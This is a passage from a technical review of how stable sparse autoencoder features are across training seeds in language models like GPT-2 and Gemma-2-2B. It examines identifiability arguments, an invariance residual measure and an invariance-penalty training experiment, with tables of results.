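| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK | 16,384 | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
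| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, L1 penalty | 16,384 | 81% stable, 0.3% unstable |

The size of the instability depends heavily on the set-up and the measure. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. In experiments by Song and colleagues, average similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

Autoencoders with similar dictionaries can still activate different entries on the same input. When Nelson and colleagues gave the same input to two TopK autoencoders, the entries active in both made up only about 40 per cent of those active in either. Autoencoders can also learn different features while reconstructing activations about equally well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed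 activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million. But in one set-up on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features learned from 5 million tokens strictly matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local minima of the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues add a geometric explanation. Each unstable feature in their runs had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, but together these features spanned much the same subspace in every run. They reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run, because the autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently. Similarly, when Koopman modes have nearly equal eigenvalues,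 the individual modes are unstable but the subspace they span is much the same.

### Is the instability structural?

Dhor and Chen instead attribute the variability to the autoencoder's objective. Their identifiability theorem requires the dictionary to be invariant, and nothing in the objective would make it so. They conclude that tuning cannot remove the variability.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because invariance is part of a set of sufficient conditions for identifiability, and a method that doesn't meet them may be identifiable for another reason. Principal component analysis doesn't use the next layer either, yet it gives the same directions every time as long as their variances differ.

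Several results show that sparsity can also identify features, without using the next layer. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem about dictionaries that rebuild every state exactly from $k$ active entries. Any two such dictionaries are the same apart from the order and scale of their columns, provided that different sparse codes always give different states and the data include a rich enough set of examples. Nelson and colleagues prove an approximate version that allows some reconstruction error. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves recovery when features are extremely sparse, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case in which the number of features is unknown.

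Real autoencoders may not meet these conditions either, but they can still recover the true features. Song and colleagues tested a TopK autoencoder on data with 16 artificial features, 3 of them active at a time. Their theorem relies on a set of $3 \times \binom{16}{3}^2 = 940{,}800$ examples in this case, but the autoencoder recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97 after training on 50,000.

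Non-identifiability requires a separate proof, which Nelson and colleagues give for the codes. They construct a dictionary for which there is always a second encoder that reconstructs the states equally well but activates different entries on some inputs. The codes can therefore be undetermined even when the dictionary is perfectly stable. The proof does not involve the next layer.

The differences between types of autoencoder also count against the structural explanation. None of the types that Gerasimov and colleagues tested has an invariance term, so its absence can't explain why the share of unstable features ranged from 0.3 to 12 per cent. The share was lowest for the L1 objective, which Dhor and Chen analyse, but the L1 version explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for TopK at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found TopK more stable than L1 after tuning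 each for consistency, so it is unclear which type is more stable. There is some evidence that tuning has limits, since about 8 per cent of TopK features remained unstable after Gerasimov and colleagues trained on 10 billion tokens.

Invariance may also be the wrong requirement for a useful feature. If a layer uses a feature once and then overwrites it, a dictionary can accommodate this with an eigenvalue of zero, but the dictionary fails to be invariant when the layer combines features nonlinearly. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and the layer writes a new feature $c$ that is 1 only when both are 1. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 1 half the time, the best linear prediction of $c$ from them misses a third of its variance. All three could still be clear, causally important features, because the dictionary fails only due to the layer computing a nonlinear function of $a$ and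 $b$.

### The residual on public autoencoders

To measure how far a dictionary is from invariance, Dhor and Chen use the relative error of the fit:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\lVert Y - AX - B\,\Xi\rVert_F}{\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

The comparison used the 32 features that were active most often in each public autoencoder. At the middle layers, their residuals were 0.636 for GPT-2 small, 0.544 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.524 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Random directions had residuals between 0.350 and 0.447, and the usual dictionary of principal components and cosines had residuals of 0.301 or less.

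Choosing the features differently can reverse the result. The table shows the median ratio of the autoencoder's residual to the usual dictionary's residual across models, layers and dictionary sizes.

| How the features were chosen | Ratio of residuals |
|---|---|
| Most often active | 2.05 |
| At random among features that are ever active | 1.70 |
| Highest average activation | 1.36 |
| Highest variance | 0.70 |
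| One at a time, to explain the most variance | 0.63 |

Before the test, Dhor and Chen specified that autoencoders should have the highest residual, and the usual dictionary the lowest, in at least 80 per cent of cases. This order held in 49 per cent of 75 cases. They accept that the gap applies to the features people are most likely to read, not to the autoencoder's whole span.

More fundamentally, a subset of an invariant dictionary need not be invariant, because predicting the subset's next values may require the features left out. In the exact example with observables $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1^2$, removing $x_1^2$ leaves a set that isn't invariant. Testing 32 features out of 16,000 or more therefore reveals little about the full dictionary, whatever the result.

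Whitening also affects the residual. Without it, the GPT-2 autoencoder's residual was 0.287, slightly lower than the usual dictionary's, because observables that are mostly zero are easy to predict. Whitening is a sensible correction, but it does not change the dictionary's span. The residual therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, although exact invariance does not.

Dhor and Chen also fitted the eigenvalues on separate samples of text. In eight of nine layers, the eigenvalues were less reproducible with the autoencoder features than with the usual dictionary, by factors of 1.1 to 5.7. The autoencoder's features were fixed and only the text changed, so this result doesn't explain why training with a different seed produces different features. Dhor and Chen nevertheless equate this instability with the variability between seeds that others report.

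### Training for invariance

The most direct test adds an invariance penalty to the autoencoder's objective:

$$\gamma\,\lVert z(x_{\ell+1}) - A\,z(x_\ell) - B\,u_\ell\rVert_2^2$$

Training now adjusts the features so that a linear map predicts their next values. Dhor and Chen trained TopK autoencoders with 3,072 entries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using three seeds for each value of $\gamma$. Each state's code had 32 active entries, so the penalty couldn't improve the result by making the codes denser.

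| Measure | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance residual | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Split-half distance between eigenvalues | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Share of variance not reconstructed | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| Share of features ever active | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of features between seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |

The split-half distance fell by 41 per cent, so the eigenvalues became steadier. But reconstruction got worse, and more features were dead (never active). At $\gamma = 10$, only 4 per cent of the features were ever active.

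The average similarity between features from different seeds fell, although reducing the residual should have raised it if missing invariance caused the differences between seeds. Dead features could account for the fall. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the closest of 3,072 others. If the averages include dead features and these point in random directions, the similarity among live features is about 0.64 both with and without the penalty. Even then, the penalty would not have produced the improvement that the structural explanation predicts.

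Lower residuals also may not have caused the steadier eigenvalues. In autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the split-half distance fell by 22 per cent although the residual rose from 0.413 to 0.435. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that the two measures don't always fall together, but still regard the TopK result as evidence that invariance is what makes the eigenvalues steadier. They don't recommend the L1 penalty as a way to fix unstable features.

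They also didn't test whether the penalised features are easier to interpret. A mode built from an autoencoder's entries is a weighted mixture of them, so it can be hard to interpret even when every entry has a clear meaning. Automated interpretability scores wouldn't be sufficient evidence by themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some features still received high scores for their explanations, although few of them reappeared with another seed.

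### Other ways to connect layers

Some sparse methods use more than one set of activations. A transcoder learns sparse features that reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, and a crosscoder uses one sparse code to rebuild the activations of several layers. Neither imposes the dynamical constraint that each feature's next value be a fixed linear function of the features' current values. Adding this constraint makes it possible to assign eigenvalues to the features' evolution.

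Some evidence suggests that persistent features are more likely to be stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features with a match in the next layer were mostly stable. However, stable features were also active on 0.44 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.18 per cent for unstable ones, and features that occur often may be easier to learn at both layers. Comparing persistent and short-lived features that are equally common would show whether persistence itself predicts which features survive a change of seed.
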